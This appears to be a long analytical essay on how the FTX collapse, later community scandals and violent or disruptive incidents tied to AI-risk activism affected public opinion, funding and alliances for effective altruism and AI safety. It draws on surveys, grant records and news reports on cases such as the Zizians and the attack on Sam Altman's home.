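If 1.5% of the public know of EA, the middle of the Pulse estimate, and 60% of those people also know of FTX, then about 0.9% of adults know of both. The 60% is an assumption, as the actual share is not public, but the share should be well above the 16% for all adults because people who follow EA are likely to have come across its biggest scandal. If the drop among people who know of both is 1.1 points, halfway between the gaps of 1.2 and 1.0 that Pulse found, the average fall across all adults is about 0.01 points.

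An ordinary survey could not detect a change this small. If individual ratings typically vary by about 1.3 points around the average, the difference between two surveys of 5,600 people each has a margin of error of about 0.05 points, five times the size of the change. The early surveys found that average attitudes held up, but we would expect that result even if everyone who knew of the connection had been appalled.

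Suppose that 80% of people who follow AI policy or philanthropy closely know EA, and that 90% of those know of FTX. The average for this audience would then fall by about 0.8 points, eighty times as much as for the general public.

| Audience | Know EA | Of those, know of FTX | Average fall, if the drop is 1.1 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| US public | 1.5% | 60% (assumed) | 0.01 |
| US public, if everyone who claims to know EA really did | 12% | 60% (assumed) | 0.08 |
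| US public, if attacks on EA made it much better known | 5% (assumed) | 100% (assumed) | 0.06 |
| Informed audience | 80% (assumed) | 90% (assumed) | 0.8 |

The test of awareness matters because a pollster who believed everyone who claimed to know EA would overestimate the damage eightfold, as the second row shows. The third row is a rough guess at the situation after September 2026. Even if awareness had more than tripled and everyone who knew EA had also heard of FTX, the public average would have fallen by less than a tenth of a point.

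A survey of EA's own members provides a rough check on the last row. Nearly all of them knew about the scandal, and in December 2022 their satisfaction with EA was down by half a point to a point on a ten-point scale. The survey asked a different question on a different scale, but it suggests that a fall of about 0.8 points in a well-informed group is at least plausible.

The calculation covers only opinion of the movement. For FTX to make someone less worried about AI, that person would also have to know that effective altruists warn about it and see the fraud as a reason to doubt them. Fewer people would meet these conditions, so the direct effect on public concern about AI should be smaller still.

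### Why the gap in ratings may not be a loss

The calculation assumes that learning about FTX caused people to rate EA 1.1 points lower, but Pulse found a correlation, which could have other explanations.

Many critics may have first heard of EA because of the fraud. Suppose 100 people know of EA, and half of them also know of FTX. Of those 50, 15 learned about EA from news of the fraud and rate it 2. The other 35 already knew of EA and rate it 5.6, as do the 50 people who have never heard of FTX. The group that knows of FTX then averages about 4.5, roughly 1.1 points lower than the other group, even though nobody has changed their mind.

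The scandal would still have hurt EA in this example, since it gave 15 people a bad first impression. But telling EA's admirers about FTX might not change their opinion. Jamie Elsey, who wrote *Wave 2 of Pulse* (2025) with David Moss, gave the same warning in a discussion of it. Most people with a negative view of EA knew of FTX, by the looser standard of awareness, but some may have encountered EA only through the scandal.

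The way explanations were graded may have enlarged this group. A reference to a scandal counts as proof of awareness, so someone who knows only that a crypto fraudster believed in EA can meet the stricter standard, while someone with an equally vague but friendly idea, such as helping people effectively, probably can't. The stricter measure may therefore include more of EA's poorly informed critics than of its poorly informed admirers.

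People who know of FTX also differ from those who don't. They probably read more business and technology news, where they would have seen other criticism of EA, including the 2023 sexual harassment allegations. Some may have disliked EA already and remembered the fraud because it seemed to prove them right. Rethink Priorities similarly suggests that existing critics may appreciate having a concrete example.

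The gap could also understate the fraud's effect. Committed effective altruists know about FTX and mostly still like EA, so their high ratings would raise the average of the group that knows of both. If the fraud made them like EA less, but still more than outsiders do, comparing the two groups would miss part of that decline.

An experiment could settle some of this by telling a random half of respondents about Bankman-Fried before everyone rated EA. It would measure the effect of hearing about him once in a survey, not the effect of months of news coverage. Until somebody runs one, 1.1 points is a reasonable figure for illustration but a poor estimate of how much FTX's collapse changed any particular person's opinion.

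A general change in the public mood could also be mistaken for damage from the scandal. Pulse gave people who had never heard of EA a short, neutral description and asked what they thought. In 2025, 57% responded positively, 36% were neutral and 7% were negative. Responses were slightly less favourable than in 2024, particularly among Republicans, whose positive share fell from 59% to 50%. FTX probably doesn't explain this decline, since these people hadn't heard of EA and fewer Americans remembered FTX by then. If EA's ratings had fallen by a similar amount among people who did know it, critics might easily have blamed Bankman-Fried.

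### Worry about AI kept rising

Public concern about AI grew after FTX collapsed in 2022. If the collapse had discredited the warnings about AI, we would expect concern to have fallen or stopped growing. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that 37% of Americans were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life in 2021. When Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 5,023 adults in June 2025, 50% were more concerned than excited and 10% were more excited than concerned.

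Rethink Priorities asked people how much they worried about AI's effects on their own lives and on society. Its surveys cover the period of the trial and sentencing more closely. The table combines figures from the first wave of Pulse and from Elsey and Moss's *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence (Wave 2 of Pulse)* (2025).

| How much people worried | April 2023 | July–September 2024 | February–April 2025 |
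|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 27% | 19% | 19% |
| Only a little bit | 44% | 41% | 37% |
| A fair amount | 21% | 27% | 29% |
| A lot, or nearly all the time | about 8% | 14% | about 15% |

The share who worried at least a fair amount rose from about 29% to about 44% in two years. Most of the increase came before the autumn of 2024, and Elsey and Moss thought worry might be levelling off as people got used to AI. They also expected worry to change after any major event involving AI. The Politico poll of September 2026 can't extend either series because its question was different.

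Bankman-Fried's fraud can't have directly held back public worry about AI by much. By the earlier estimate, only about 0.9% of adults know of both EA and FTX. If all of them had been worried about AI and had stopped worrying because of him, the share of worried adults would have fallen by 0.9 percentage points, compared with an actual rise of about 15. That rise doesn't prove the scandal had no effect, because OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month that FTX collapsed, and in the following years millions of people tried AI for themselves and read about its dangers. Concern might have grown even faster without the fraud.

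Daily worry about AI is also broader than fear of a catastrophe, since people may be thinking about their jobs or privacy. Pulse came closer to the AI risk movement's own claim by measuring agreement with the statement that advanced AI could pose a significant danger to humanity and might call for research, regulation or even a pause. In 2025 Americans gave it an average of 1.2 on a scale from −3 (strong disagreement) to +3 (strong agreement), almost the same as in 2024. Because the statement combines a danger with possible remedies, the score reflects both concern and support for policy, and both seem to have persisted after the scandal.

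There is little sign that the scandal divided Americans by party, as Climategate may have done for climate change. In 2024 Republicans and Democrats rated AI risk as similarly important, while Democrats rated climate change 8.7 on average and Republicans 5.8. By 2025 Democrats were somewhat more likely than Republicans to agree with statements about AI's risks, but few people in either party knew enough about EA for FTX to explain that gap.

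### Officials, journalists and AI researchers

These surveys include almost none of the people best placed to act on the connection between FTX and AI safety. The United States has 535 members of Congress and about 267 million adults, so researchers would have to run about ninety surveys the size of Pulse before they could expect to reach one member. There are more journalists who cover AI and researchers who build it, but no national sample would include enough of them to analyse separately.

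*How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?* mentions claims that people working in policy were "unusually spooked" by the collapse. One of its contributors suspected that effective altruists in policy jobs overestimate how much outsiders care about EA's troubles. Neither side had survey data. A reader asked whether anyone planned to study people in San Francisco tech, machine-learning researchers or academics in related fields, and learned of no such plans. Rethink Priorities did survey some more educated and informed Americans in early 2023, but they are a poor proxy for people who work in Congress or at AI companies.

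The estimate of 0.8 points for an informed audience may be too high for these people. It applies only if they react as strongly as the few dozen Pulse respondents who knew of both EA and FTX. A legislative aide who has worked with AI safety researchers for years has many other reasons to trust or distrust them, so one donor's crime should change her opinion less. A journalist who has just begun to cover AI has fewer such reasons, and her articles may introduce thousands of readers to both the movement and the scandal.

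Even a survey of these people's private opinions could miss courtesy stigma. An official may think as well of an AI safety group as she did before November 2022 and still decline to meet with it because she expects the public to care about its donors. She may expect this even though hardly anyone outside her circle could say what effective altruism is.

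## What scandals did to trust, funding and alliances inside the movement

Many effective altruists worked for organisations that had taken FTX's money. In December 2022 Rethink Priorities asked 1,312 effective altruists about FTX's collapse. On average, they rated their satisfaction with the EA community about half a point lower on a ten-point scale than they remembered it being at the start of November. Among the 951 who gave scores for both dates, satisfaction fell for 43%, stayed the same for 53% and rose for 4%, according to a breakdown in the comments on *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?* Two-thirds of the scores that fell did so by only one point.

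Insiders as a group reacted more strongly than the public, probably because nearly all of them knew of the connection. Individually, they may have reacted less than members of the public who knew of both EA and FTX. The fall among insiders is equivalent to about 0.7 standard deviations, roughly half the gap between those members of the public and those who knew only of EA, though the size of that gap is very uncertain.

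### What effective altruists still trusted

The collapse damaged trust in people and organisations more than belief in EA's ideas. In the December survey, 31% had lost substantial trust in EA's leaders or public figures, and 58% had new concerns about its main organisations, such as the Centre for Effective Altruism and Open Philanthropy. Only 25% had new concerns about its principles or philosophy. But 38% were less likely to associate themselves with EA in public, and some of them presumably still agreed with it but wanted to avoid stigma by association.

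People in EA who gave high priority to long-term risks, including AI, were less concerned than those who cared most about problems such as global poverty, and were more likely to think that the community had responded well. They may have been more forgiving because Bankman-Fried's Future Fund existed to support their causes, or they may already have been more committed to EA's organisations.

Rethink Priorities surveyed a smaller group of 398 between December 2023 and January 2024. Average satisfaction was 6.77, down from 6.99 shortly after the collapse. Trust in the Centre for Effective Altruism and Open Philanthropy had fallen a little further, though most respondents still trusted both. Of those surveyed, 41% agreed that EA had a leadership vacuum and 22% disagreed, while 46% wanted the community to change more than it already had because of FTX and 26% did not.

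The follow-up also gives a reason to be careful with the first survey, which relied on people's memories. Respondents whom Rethink Priorities could trace had rated their satisfaction at 7.4 on average in late 2022, but a year later they remembered it as 6.9. They may have been thinking of a later low point, after more details had come out, but the mismatch is still about as large as the fall in the first survey. The annual EA Survey was already running when FTX collapsed, and people who answered after the collapse gave lower scores than those who answered before it. This was true both of people who were deeply involved in EA and of those who weren't. Satisfaction almost certainly fell, but exactly how much is uncertain.

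Neither survey could reach people who had left altogether. Among those who stayed, 31% had stopped referring to "EA" while continuing to promote its projects or ideas, but only 2.5% had stopped donating. Recruitment seems to have become harder. Giving What We Can received about 70% fewer new pledges a month in 2023 than in 2022. The EA newsletter gained an average of 289 subscribers a month before the collapse and lost about 153 a month afterwards. EA organisations also had less money for outreach by then, so disillusionment can't explain all of the decline.

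### What the Future Fund gave, and what grantees paid back

The Future Fund made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million in its first four months. By the fund's own count, 76 of them, worth $20 million, were for AI. Longterm Wiki, a reference site, puts the total for AI safety at about $32 million, possibly because grants in the fund's other categories also paid for AI work. Either way, the fund spent most of its money on other things, such as preventing pandemics and building up the EA community.

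The fund distributed much of its AI money through "regrantors". It gave more than 100 of them budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars each to support promising people they knew. Regrantors made 60 of the 76 AI grants. A student could therefore become an FTX grantee by receiving a few thousand dollars through an acquaintance, without ever dealing with Bankman-Fried.

When FTX went bankrupt, the fund's whole team resigned and warned that the fund probably could not pay the grants it had promised. Longterm Wiki puts the unpaid promises at about $160 million. That seems too high, because other reports give the same figure for the fund's total pledges, and many grantees had already received their money.

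Grantees who had already been paid risked having to return the money. American bankruptcy law lets the administrators of a failed company reclaim some of the payments it made before it failed, particularly gifts, to repay creditors, even if the recipients are innocent. In an EA Forum post about the work of Open Philanthropy's lawyers, Molly quoted a court-appointed examiner who found that FTX had made over 1,200 charitable donations. The estate had recovered about $70 million from more than 50 non-profits without suing them. Even people with grants under $50,000 had received letters demanding the money back.

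The largest known repayment in EA came from Effective Ventures, the umbrella charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, Giving What We Can and the careers service 80,000 Hours. Its British and American branches paid the FTX estate $26,786,503, the full amount they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. They also hired the law firm Mintz, which found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known of the fraud. The charity then decided to break up, partly because the collapse had made the drawbacks of centralisation obvious. While its projects shared a legal structure, a claim against the charity threatened all of them, including any that had never received money from FTX.

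AI safety organisations had very different experiences with FTX money. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which had received $1.25 million, wrote in *Funding from FTX* (2022) that the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, and later returned it, less legal and administrative expenses. ARC acknowledged that the decision was easy because it had spent little of the money and other supporters were willing to replace it. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) also returned all its FTX funds. In October 2023, the FTX estate went to court for information about $6.5 million that the Center for AI Safety had received, according to PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit*.

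Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong and a conference campus in Berkeley, had the hardest time. It had spent nearly all of the roughly $4 million it received from FTX on the work FTX wanted to support. It offered the FTX estate much of what it had left, but the estate refused and sued. By late 2024 the case was over, but Lightcone had only $200,000 in the bank. In *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, it asked readers for about $3 million to cover the next year. Most of its earlier funders could no longer support it or expected to give less, for reasons it considered mostly unrelated to how much good it did.

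Anthropic was in a much better position than the non-profits, because FTX had bought shares in it. The estate could sell those shares to other investors without asking the company for anything, whereas a grant leaves the donor with nothing to sell. The shares sold for more than $880 million (Fortune, 2025), over twelve times the amount the examiner reported as recovered from non-profits.

### Why one donor's crime affected everyone

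A scandal can hurt organisations that took no money from the guilty donor, even if nobody thinks less of them, because they may have to compete for funding with the organisations that did. Suppose a field has ten organisations of equal size, and two donors support five each. One donor goes to prison, and all ten organisations apply to the other. If she still has money for only five, she may well choose some of the new applicants and drop some of the groups she used to support.

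Donors do not seem to have left in large numbers in 2023. *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?* collects reports from people who raised money for Effective Ventures' projects. They thought that by far the biggest loss was FTX's own giving. A couple of large donors had become more cautious about funding EA community-building, a few had given more to make up for FTX, and most had hardly changed. Fundraising for specific causes seemed almost unaffected. These were fundraisers' impressions, not financial records, but they suggest that donors distinguished between the movement and its causes.

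Total funding later recovered as Coefficient Giving more than doubled its AI safety grants between 2024 and 2025, but the field now relied even more on that one funder. In 2024 Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of that money, withdrew from several areas that made up less than 5% of its giving. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, attributes the withdrawal to Dustin Moskovitz's worries about his reputation. Moskovitz has replied that "PR" is too narrow a term for the burden, which includes the time and energy spent defending unusual projects, and that he would like other donors to share it. Neither account establishes that FTX caused the change, but the episode shows why courtesy stigma does more harm when there are few donors, since a project that one donor is reluctant to defend may have no other source of funding.

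### Misconduct and offensive conduct

The later community scandals were much less clear-cut legally. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried, and his colleague Caroline Ellison received a two-year sentence (Fortune, 2024). TIME's February 2023 article reported accusations of sexual harassment and abuse rather than criminal charges. Effective altruists also learned in early 2023 of alleged sexual misconduct by a senior figure, and some criticised how the Centre for Effective Altruism's community health team had handled it. Nick Bostrom was not accused of a crime. He apologised for an offensive email about race that he had written decades earlier, and some readers found the apology badly inadequate.

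These events came after the December 2022 survey, so its results can't reflect them. In the follow-up a year later, 304 people gave reasons for being dissatisfied with EA. FTX was a very important reason for 13% of them, and scandals involving harassment for only 3%. But 38% mentioned diversity, inclusion or discrimination as a reason of some importance, more than any other reason. Someone unhappy with how EA treats women could have given that answer without naming a particular scandal, so the 3% probably understates the damage. Women and non-binary respondents were already more worried than men about the community and its norms in December 2022, before the TIME article, so the article may have confirmed an existing concern more than it created a new one.

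Insiders and hostile outsiders also care about different things. *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (Torres, 2026) emphasizes Effective Ventures' $18.5 million purchase of a grand country house in Oxfordshire, and compares EA's leaders to television preachers who live in luxury. Fewer than 1% of the dissatisfied insiders gave the house as a very important reason for their dissatisfaction. But the purchase is easy for outsiders to understand, and it may be more memorable than the details of a bankruptcy.

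Bostrom's email matters more for alliances than for the arguments about AI risk. His views on race have no bearing on whether a superintelligent system would be hard to control. But someone who studies racial bias in AI may reasonably not want to speak at the same events as him, and her colleagues may think less of her if she does.

### What a potential partner has to consider

Suppose a trade union is invited to campaign with an AI safety group for compulsory testing of new models. Its leaders might decide as follows:

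join if: gain from the campaign > cost of taking part + chance that members object × harm if they do

Suppose the campaign is worth 10 to the union, in arbitrary units, and the drawbacks of taking part amount to 4, not counting objections from members. A 20% chance of an objection that would do harm worth 20 adds an expected harm of 4. The total is 8, so the union joins. If a scandal doubles the chance of an objection to 40%, the total rises to 12 and the union stays out. The scandal would not change the decision if the campaign were worth only 3, because the union would refuse anyway, or if it were worth 20, because the union would still join.

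A scandal therefore changes the decisions of partners who were already nearly undecided. We would need some reason to think an alliance was likely before November 2022 to blame FTX for its failure.

Most researchers who study the harms of present-day AI disagreed with the AI risk movement about priorities before the FTX scandal. Émile Torres recalls a colleague at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk calling EA "the devil" in 2019, and Torres largely agreed within months. Transformer quotes a Brookings Institution complaint that mainstream AI safety often puts "abstract future scenarios" ahead of harms to marginalised people. Someone who holds this view would object to the movement's agenda even if its donors had done nothing wrong. FTX did give such critics useful material, and Torres's list of EA's faults begins with Bankman-Fried. The harassment reports and Bostrom's email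 probably did more than FTX to deter the few researchers who might have cooperated with the movement, because they study discrimination.

Unions and religious groups have often had little to gain from allying with the AI safety community. Their members worry more about jobs, surveillance and children than about extinction, and the AI safety community has long feared that taking up those concerns would push extinction out of any resulting law. The policy commentator Anton Leicht still thinks it would. He argues that the movement's main assets are its expert credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a clumsy popular campaign could lose both. Alex McCoy, who builds left-wing coalitions for the advocacy group Humans First, replies that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, that organised groups will decide what the law contains, and that the AI safety community's concerns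 will be left out if it doesn't take part.

McCoy's argument seems stronger where the two sides want the same rule. For example, a union can want employers to test AI systems before using them without accepting a theory about superintelligence. But a union might also accept a deal that protects jobs and drops the testing of dangerous models, which supports Leicht's argument. Both arguments are about what each partner wants, so neither depends on FTX.

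A loose alliance also requires less commitment than a joint organisation. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which has warned about AI for years, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support for it and scientific agreement that it is safe. Its signatories included Steve Bannon, President Trump's former strategist, and Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI. Neither was likely to be seen as an effective altruist. The FTX scandal clearly hadn't stopped people outside the movement from publicly supporting the cause, but signing a statement along with many others is weak evidence that someone would share staff, money or a platform.

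Conservative populists now have a stronger reason to keep their distance from effective altruists. *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026) describes how the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not Effective Altruism" and helped set off a feud between effective altruists and the White House. A Republican who works openly with an EA-funded group may now look disloyal. This risk comes mostly from the feud, although critics can make it worse by mentioning Bankman-Fried.

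Different partners also object to different things, so an organisation that reassures one may give another a new reason for distrust. A former Biden official told Politico that Silicon Valley sees effective altruists as almost as left-wing as Senator Elizabeth Warren, while the left in Washington thinks they are "the devil". In late 2024 Lightcone expected to work better with the incoming Trump administration than most AI safety groups would, because it had avoided both parties and opposed what it called "woke-ish forms of mob justice". That record might reassure a populist, but it would put off many researchers who study discrimination.

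### Closeness to AI companies

Some critics think EA's ties to AI companies are a more serious problem than its ties to Bankman-Fried. Williams objects to these ties and also thinks the movement is too willing to hand the future over to AI. Torres calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and warned in September 2026 that the company's stock market flotation would bring EA billions of dollars.

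Anthropic went public on 19 November, the Associated Press reported. Fortune reported in October that its seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI safety, but even a small share could make the field dependent on a single source of money again, this time a company it is supposed to scrutinise. Suppose a researcher's salary comes from donated Anthropic shares, and Congress considers a pause in training the most powerful models. The pause would probably lower the share price and with it next year's grants. She might support it anyway, but outsiders could fairly wonder whether her funding had affected her advice.

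The critics are probably right that a financial interest in an AI company is a greater threat to trust in the people warning about AI risk than Bankman-Fried's fraud. The fraud ended in 2022 and had little to do with how dangerous AI is. A financial interest lasts as long as someone holds the shares, and it bears directly on questions such as whether a model is safe to release.

But Torres goes too far in treating Anthropic and EA as nearly the same thing. Shared founders, donors and ideas are evidence of influence, but they don't show that either controls the other. Parts of the technology industry also see the movement as an enemy. Transformer reports that the investor Marc Andreessen has dismissed efforts to warn the public about AI as propaganda paid for with "dark money". EA may be most accurately described as close to one company and a nuisance to its competitors.

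EA's defenders can reply that its early work made AI risk respectable. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* took the subject from obscure blogs to the New York Times bestseller list, and effective altruists paid for research when few others would. Lightcone claims that ideas from LessWrong have heavily influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. It also quotes Matt Clifford, who helped the British government prepare an international AI summit. He was struck that the risks people in China wanted to discuss were extremely similar to those in a LessWrong or EA Forum post, though he didn't know how much of the similarity was due to the forums.

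But the same influence helped create the AI companies. *Superintelligence* was part of the motivation for founding OpenAI, according to Transformer, so the book that made concern about AI respectable may also have sped up the race its readers feared. Lightcone, which is unusually frank about this, estimates that its wider social circle has done about as much harm as good, and isn't sure which is greater.

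The defence is therefore fairly convincing as history, but it doesn't answer the critics' complaint about the present. Someone can be grateful that effective altruists took AI risk seriously in 2014 and still not trust them to judge a company that employs their friends. ARC ended its connection with FTX by returning a grant. Effective altruists who wanted to end their connection with the AI companies would have to give up jobs, shares and access to unreleased models, and many of them believe these are their best chance of making AI safe.

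## Violence and disruptive protest in the name of AI risk

The protest groups own no shares in AI companies, so that complaint doesn't apply to them. But they have had to answer for people who blocked the doors of AI companies, threatened staff or attacked premises. Reporters have also linked the rationalist community to several killings by a group that reportedly worries about AI, among many other things.

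### The Zizians

The group is named after Jack LaSota, known as Ziz, whom authorities describe as its leader. The San Mateo Daily Journal reports that six deaths since 2022 are tied to its members. One member died during an attack on a California landlord, who was himself later killed. The parents of another member, Michelle Zajko, were shot at their Pennsylvania home on New Year's Eve 2022. In January 2025, a highway shootout in Vermont killed US Border Patrol agent David Maland and another member of the group.

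These killings are hard to attribute to concern about AI risk. Members reportedly hold radical beliefs about veganism, animal rights and gender identity as well as AI, and the victims, a landlord, a married couple and a border agent, are not obvious targets for someone who fears superintelligent AI. The prosecutor who charged Zajko with her parents' murder told reporters that it was hard to speculate about the motive.

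The press has described the group's origins in different ways. VTDigger (2026) calls it an offshoot of the rationalist movement in the San Francisco Bay Area. The San Mateo Daily Journal's report describes a group of young, highly intelligent computer scientists and doesn't mention rationalists. LaSota's lawyers say she rejects the word "Zizian" and denies that she and her friends formed a cult.

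LaSota was already in open conflict with mainstream rationalists three years before the first death. She faced charges over a 2019 protest in California at a retreat of the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches rationalist methods. Authorities allege that she faked her own death to escape those charges, according to WHYY's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges*. Holding the killings against AI safety requires showing both that the group came out of rationalist circles, for which there is decent evidence, and that fear of AI led it to kill, for which there is very little.

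### Stop AI and the alarm at OpenAI

Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded Stop AI after a dispute with PauseAI over breaking the law. In *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026), Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, said, "I kicked them out." Stop AI's blockades of OpenAI and Reichstadter's hunger strike outside Anthropic were disruptive but not violent. In November 2025 the group made national news when a member of its legal defence team served Sam Altman with a subpoena on stage at a San Francisco theatre.

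The same month, Kirchner reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence during an argument with Matthew Hall, one of the group's leaders, and allegedly assaulted him. Kirchner then disappeared. Callers told police that he had threatened to go to OpenAI's offices and "murder people", and the company told employees at its headquarters to shelter in place. Stop AI has since said that it removed both founders in 2025 and that its current leaders are committed to nonviolence.

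News reports named Stop AI in this case because Kirchner had helped found it. That is a much closer tie than a few messages in a public forum. The group can't dismiss him as a stranger, though it can fairly point out that its own members alerted the authorities.

### The attack on Altman's home

Prosecutors allege that Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, travelled to San Francisco to kill OpenAI CEO Sam Altman. According to the Associated Press's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026), the fire at Altman's home on 10 April damaged a gate, and Moreno-Gama threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters less than an hour later. The attack injured nobody.

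The Moreno-Gama case has the clearest connection to AI risk. Police found him carrying a document that discussed "our impending extinction" and called for killing AI executives and investors, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026).

His public defender called the attack "a vandalism case" that prosecutors had inflated for political gain, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*. She has also said that he was suffering from acute psychosis at the time. An FBI official described the attack as planned, which could be true even if he was psychotic. Maxwell (2026) reported in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* that police were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel on his behalf, and were considering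 whether she had helped him.

Reporters and commentators differed in how widely they cast blame. The Associated Press headline referred only to a man accused of an attack. A Fortune (2026) headline called him an "AI doomer", a label that critics apply to anyone who warns of extinction. Goldman's article was about two organisations "facing questions", and some people online called the accused man a "PauseAI activist". Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, cast blame most widely. Two days after the attack, he wrote, "The doomers need to take a serious look at what they have helped incite," as quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026).

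The Future of Life Institute, PauseAI's largest single funder, condemned the attack the same day. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) also condemned it and gave unusually specific details about the suspect. He had joined PauseAI's public chat server about two years earlier, held no role and attended no events. None of his 34 messages explicitly called for violence, but moderators had flagged one as ambiguous and warned him. PauseAI also admitted that after the attack a moderator had started deleting his messages, which was routine when banning someone, but stopped when colleagues realised that investigators might need them. If PauseAI had not disclosed this, critics could later have presented the deletions as a cover-up.

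Stop AI had also encountered him online. It said he joined its forum, introduced himself and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" He got a firm yes and stopped posting there several months before the attack.

### Threats with other motives

Many threats against AI companies have little or nothing to do with extinction. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) reports that San Francisco police have responded to several threats against employees of Anthropic and OpenAI. Five days after the attack on Altman's home, a man got into Anthropic's lobby and told a guard that one of its executives was "going to be killed" and that he needed to warn someone. Police made no arrest. Another man, who had applied for a job at Anthropic under a false name, allegedly threatened employees' children as punishment for a supposed theft. In December,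 South Korean police raided the home of a man who had told Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, that he would blow up the company's headquarters. According to AFP's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026), he was apparently joking because the chatbot's answers had frustrated him.

Local anger about data centres is another source of threats. In April somebody fired shots into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis city councillor who had backed a data centre, and he found a note reading "No data centers". Researchers at Princeton counted at least six cases within a year in which people threatened or harassed local officials over data centres or AI policy. Residents who oppose data centres mostly complain about electricity bills and noise. A total for "anti-AI violence" that includes such cases is therefore weak evidence about the AI risk movement.

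The table gives the position of the main cases at the date shown. The defendants are innocent unless a court convicts them.

| Person | Accusation | Position | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teresa Youngblut (Zizians) | Murder of David Maland | Pleaded not guilty; prosecutors are seeking the death penalty; no trial date in June 2026 | VTDigger |
| Michelle Zajko (Zizians) | Murder of her parents | Charged in June 2026; denies it; in jail in Maryland on other charges | San Mateo Daily Journal |
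| Maximilian Snyder (Zizians) | Murder of the California landlord | Facing the charge in early 2026 | WHYY |
| Jack LaSota (Zizians) | Possessing a gun as a fugitive | Case open in November 2026; will represent herself | Fenton |
| Guido Reichstadter (Stop AI, formerly) | Breaking a court order to stay away from OpenAI | Entered jail in December 2025 | Goldman |
| Sam Kirchner (Stop AI, formerly) | Assaulting a colleague; threatening OpenAI staff | Missing in April 2026 | Goldman |
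| Daniel Moreno-Gama | Attempted murder, attempted arson and federal explosives and firearm offences | Pleaded not guilty; in July 2026 a judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August | ABC7 San Francisco |

### What the flank experiments predict

The experiments on radical flanks give some idea of how these events should affect public opinion, but blockades and firebombs need separate predictions.

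A blockade would probably make people dislike Stop AI but have little effect on how much they worry about AI. PauseAI might gain a little support by comparison. Probably fewer than one American in twenty knows of both groups. If one in twenty did, and their support for PauseAI rose by the 0.14 standard deviations that Simpson and colleagues found, average support across the public would rise by 0.007 standard deviations, which is too little for an ordinary poll to detect.

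Even this may be too optimistic. Stop AI's founders came from PauseAI, and in the American experiment by Dasch and colleagues, where the radical and moderate groups had a similar history, the moderates gained nothing significant. The Austrian experiment is more encouraging for PauseAI, because moderates there gained by distancing themselves from the radicals.

The attack on Altman's home fits the experiments less well, because Moreno-Gama acted for no group, and many news reports mentioned PauseAI only because he had posted on its server. Readers who had never heard of PauseAI learned at the same moment that it existed and that an accused attacker had used its forum. Guilt by association seems more likely than contrast here, as Chamberlain and Madsen's review of real movements would also suggest. The best guess is a small loss of support for PauseAI among people who first heard of it this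 way, with little change in worry about AI itself.

Violence can also draw public discussion away from a movement's concerns, as the riots of the 1960s did. After the attack on Altman's home, much of the discussion was about the tone of the AI debate. San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, asked the country to reflect on "incendiary rhetoric" about AI.

Officials can respond without waiting for public opinion to shift. The US attorney, Craig Missakian, promised to treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that Moreno-Gama had meant to change public policy or coerce officials. The Associated Press account of his remarks omits that condition. Legislators who want a law like the one Congress passed against animal rights activists could cite the attack regardless of what polls show about PauseAI.

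### Do warnings of extinction encourage violence?

The argument that extinction risk justifies violence has three steps: an AI company is about to kill everyone, harming a few people is justified if it saves billions, and an attack would save them. When the stakes are this high, even a tiny effect can seem enough to justify an attack. If an attack lowered the chance of extinction by one in 100,000, it would save an expected 80,000 of the 8 billion people alive.

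The third step is the weakest. A company can replace an executive, and its competitors would carry on in the meantime. An attack also gives governments a reason to treat campaigners as a security threat and legislators a reason to avoid them. If it raised the chance of extinction by one in 100,000, for instance by turning the last few votes against a safety law, the same arithmetic would give an expected loss of 80,000 lives. Nobody can calculate such a small effect in advance, so an attacker can't tell from the high stakes whether he is saving people or killing them. The history of other movements suggests he would be doing harm. Violent protests, for example, reduced the vote for the civil rights movement's allies.

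PauseAI rejects violence against anyone regardless of this calculation, on the principle that everyone deserves to be safe, including Altman and his family. The principle is important because campaigners who opposed violence only as bad strategy would have no objection left if they came to believe it worked.

Neither reply fully answers Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic. She accepts that Elmore never advocates violence, but argues that if prominent people like Eliezer Yudkowsky keep insisting that extinction is imminent, some young and anxious followers will become radicalised without anyone asking them to. She considers the November 2025 lockdown at OpenAI a warning sign that the movement ignored.

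In the Politico poll, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, which would be about 168 million adults. Almost none of them has attacked anyone, so the belief alone doesn't make people violent. But if hearing the warnings gave each of them an extra one-in-100-million chance of attempting a serious attack, we would expect one or two attacks. No survey could detect an effect that small, but it could still get someone killed. Weiss-Blatt could therefore be right about a few people even though nearly everyone who hears the warnings stays peaceful.

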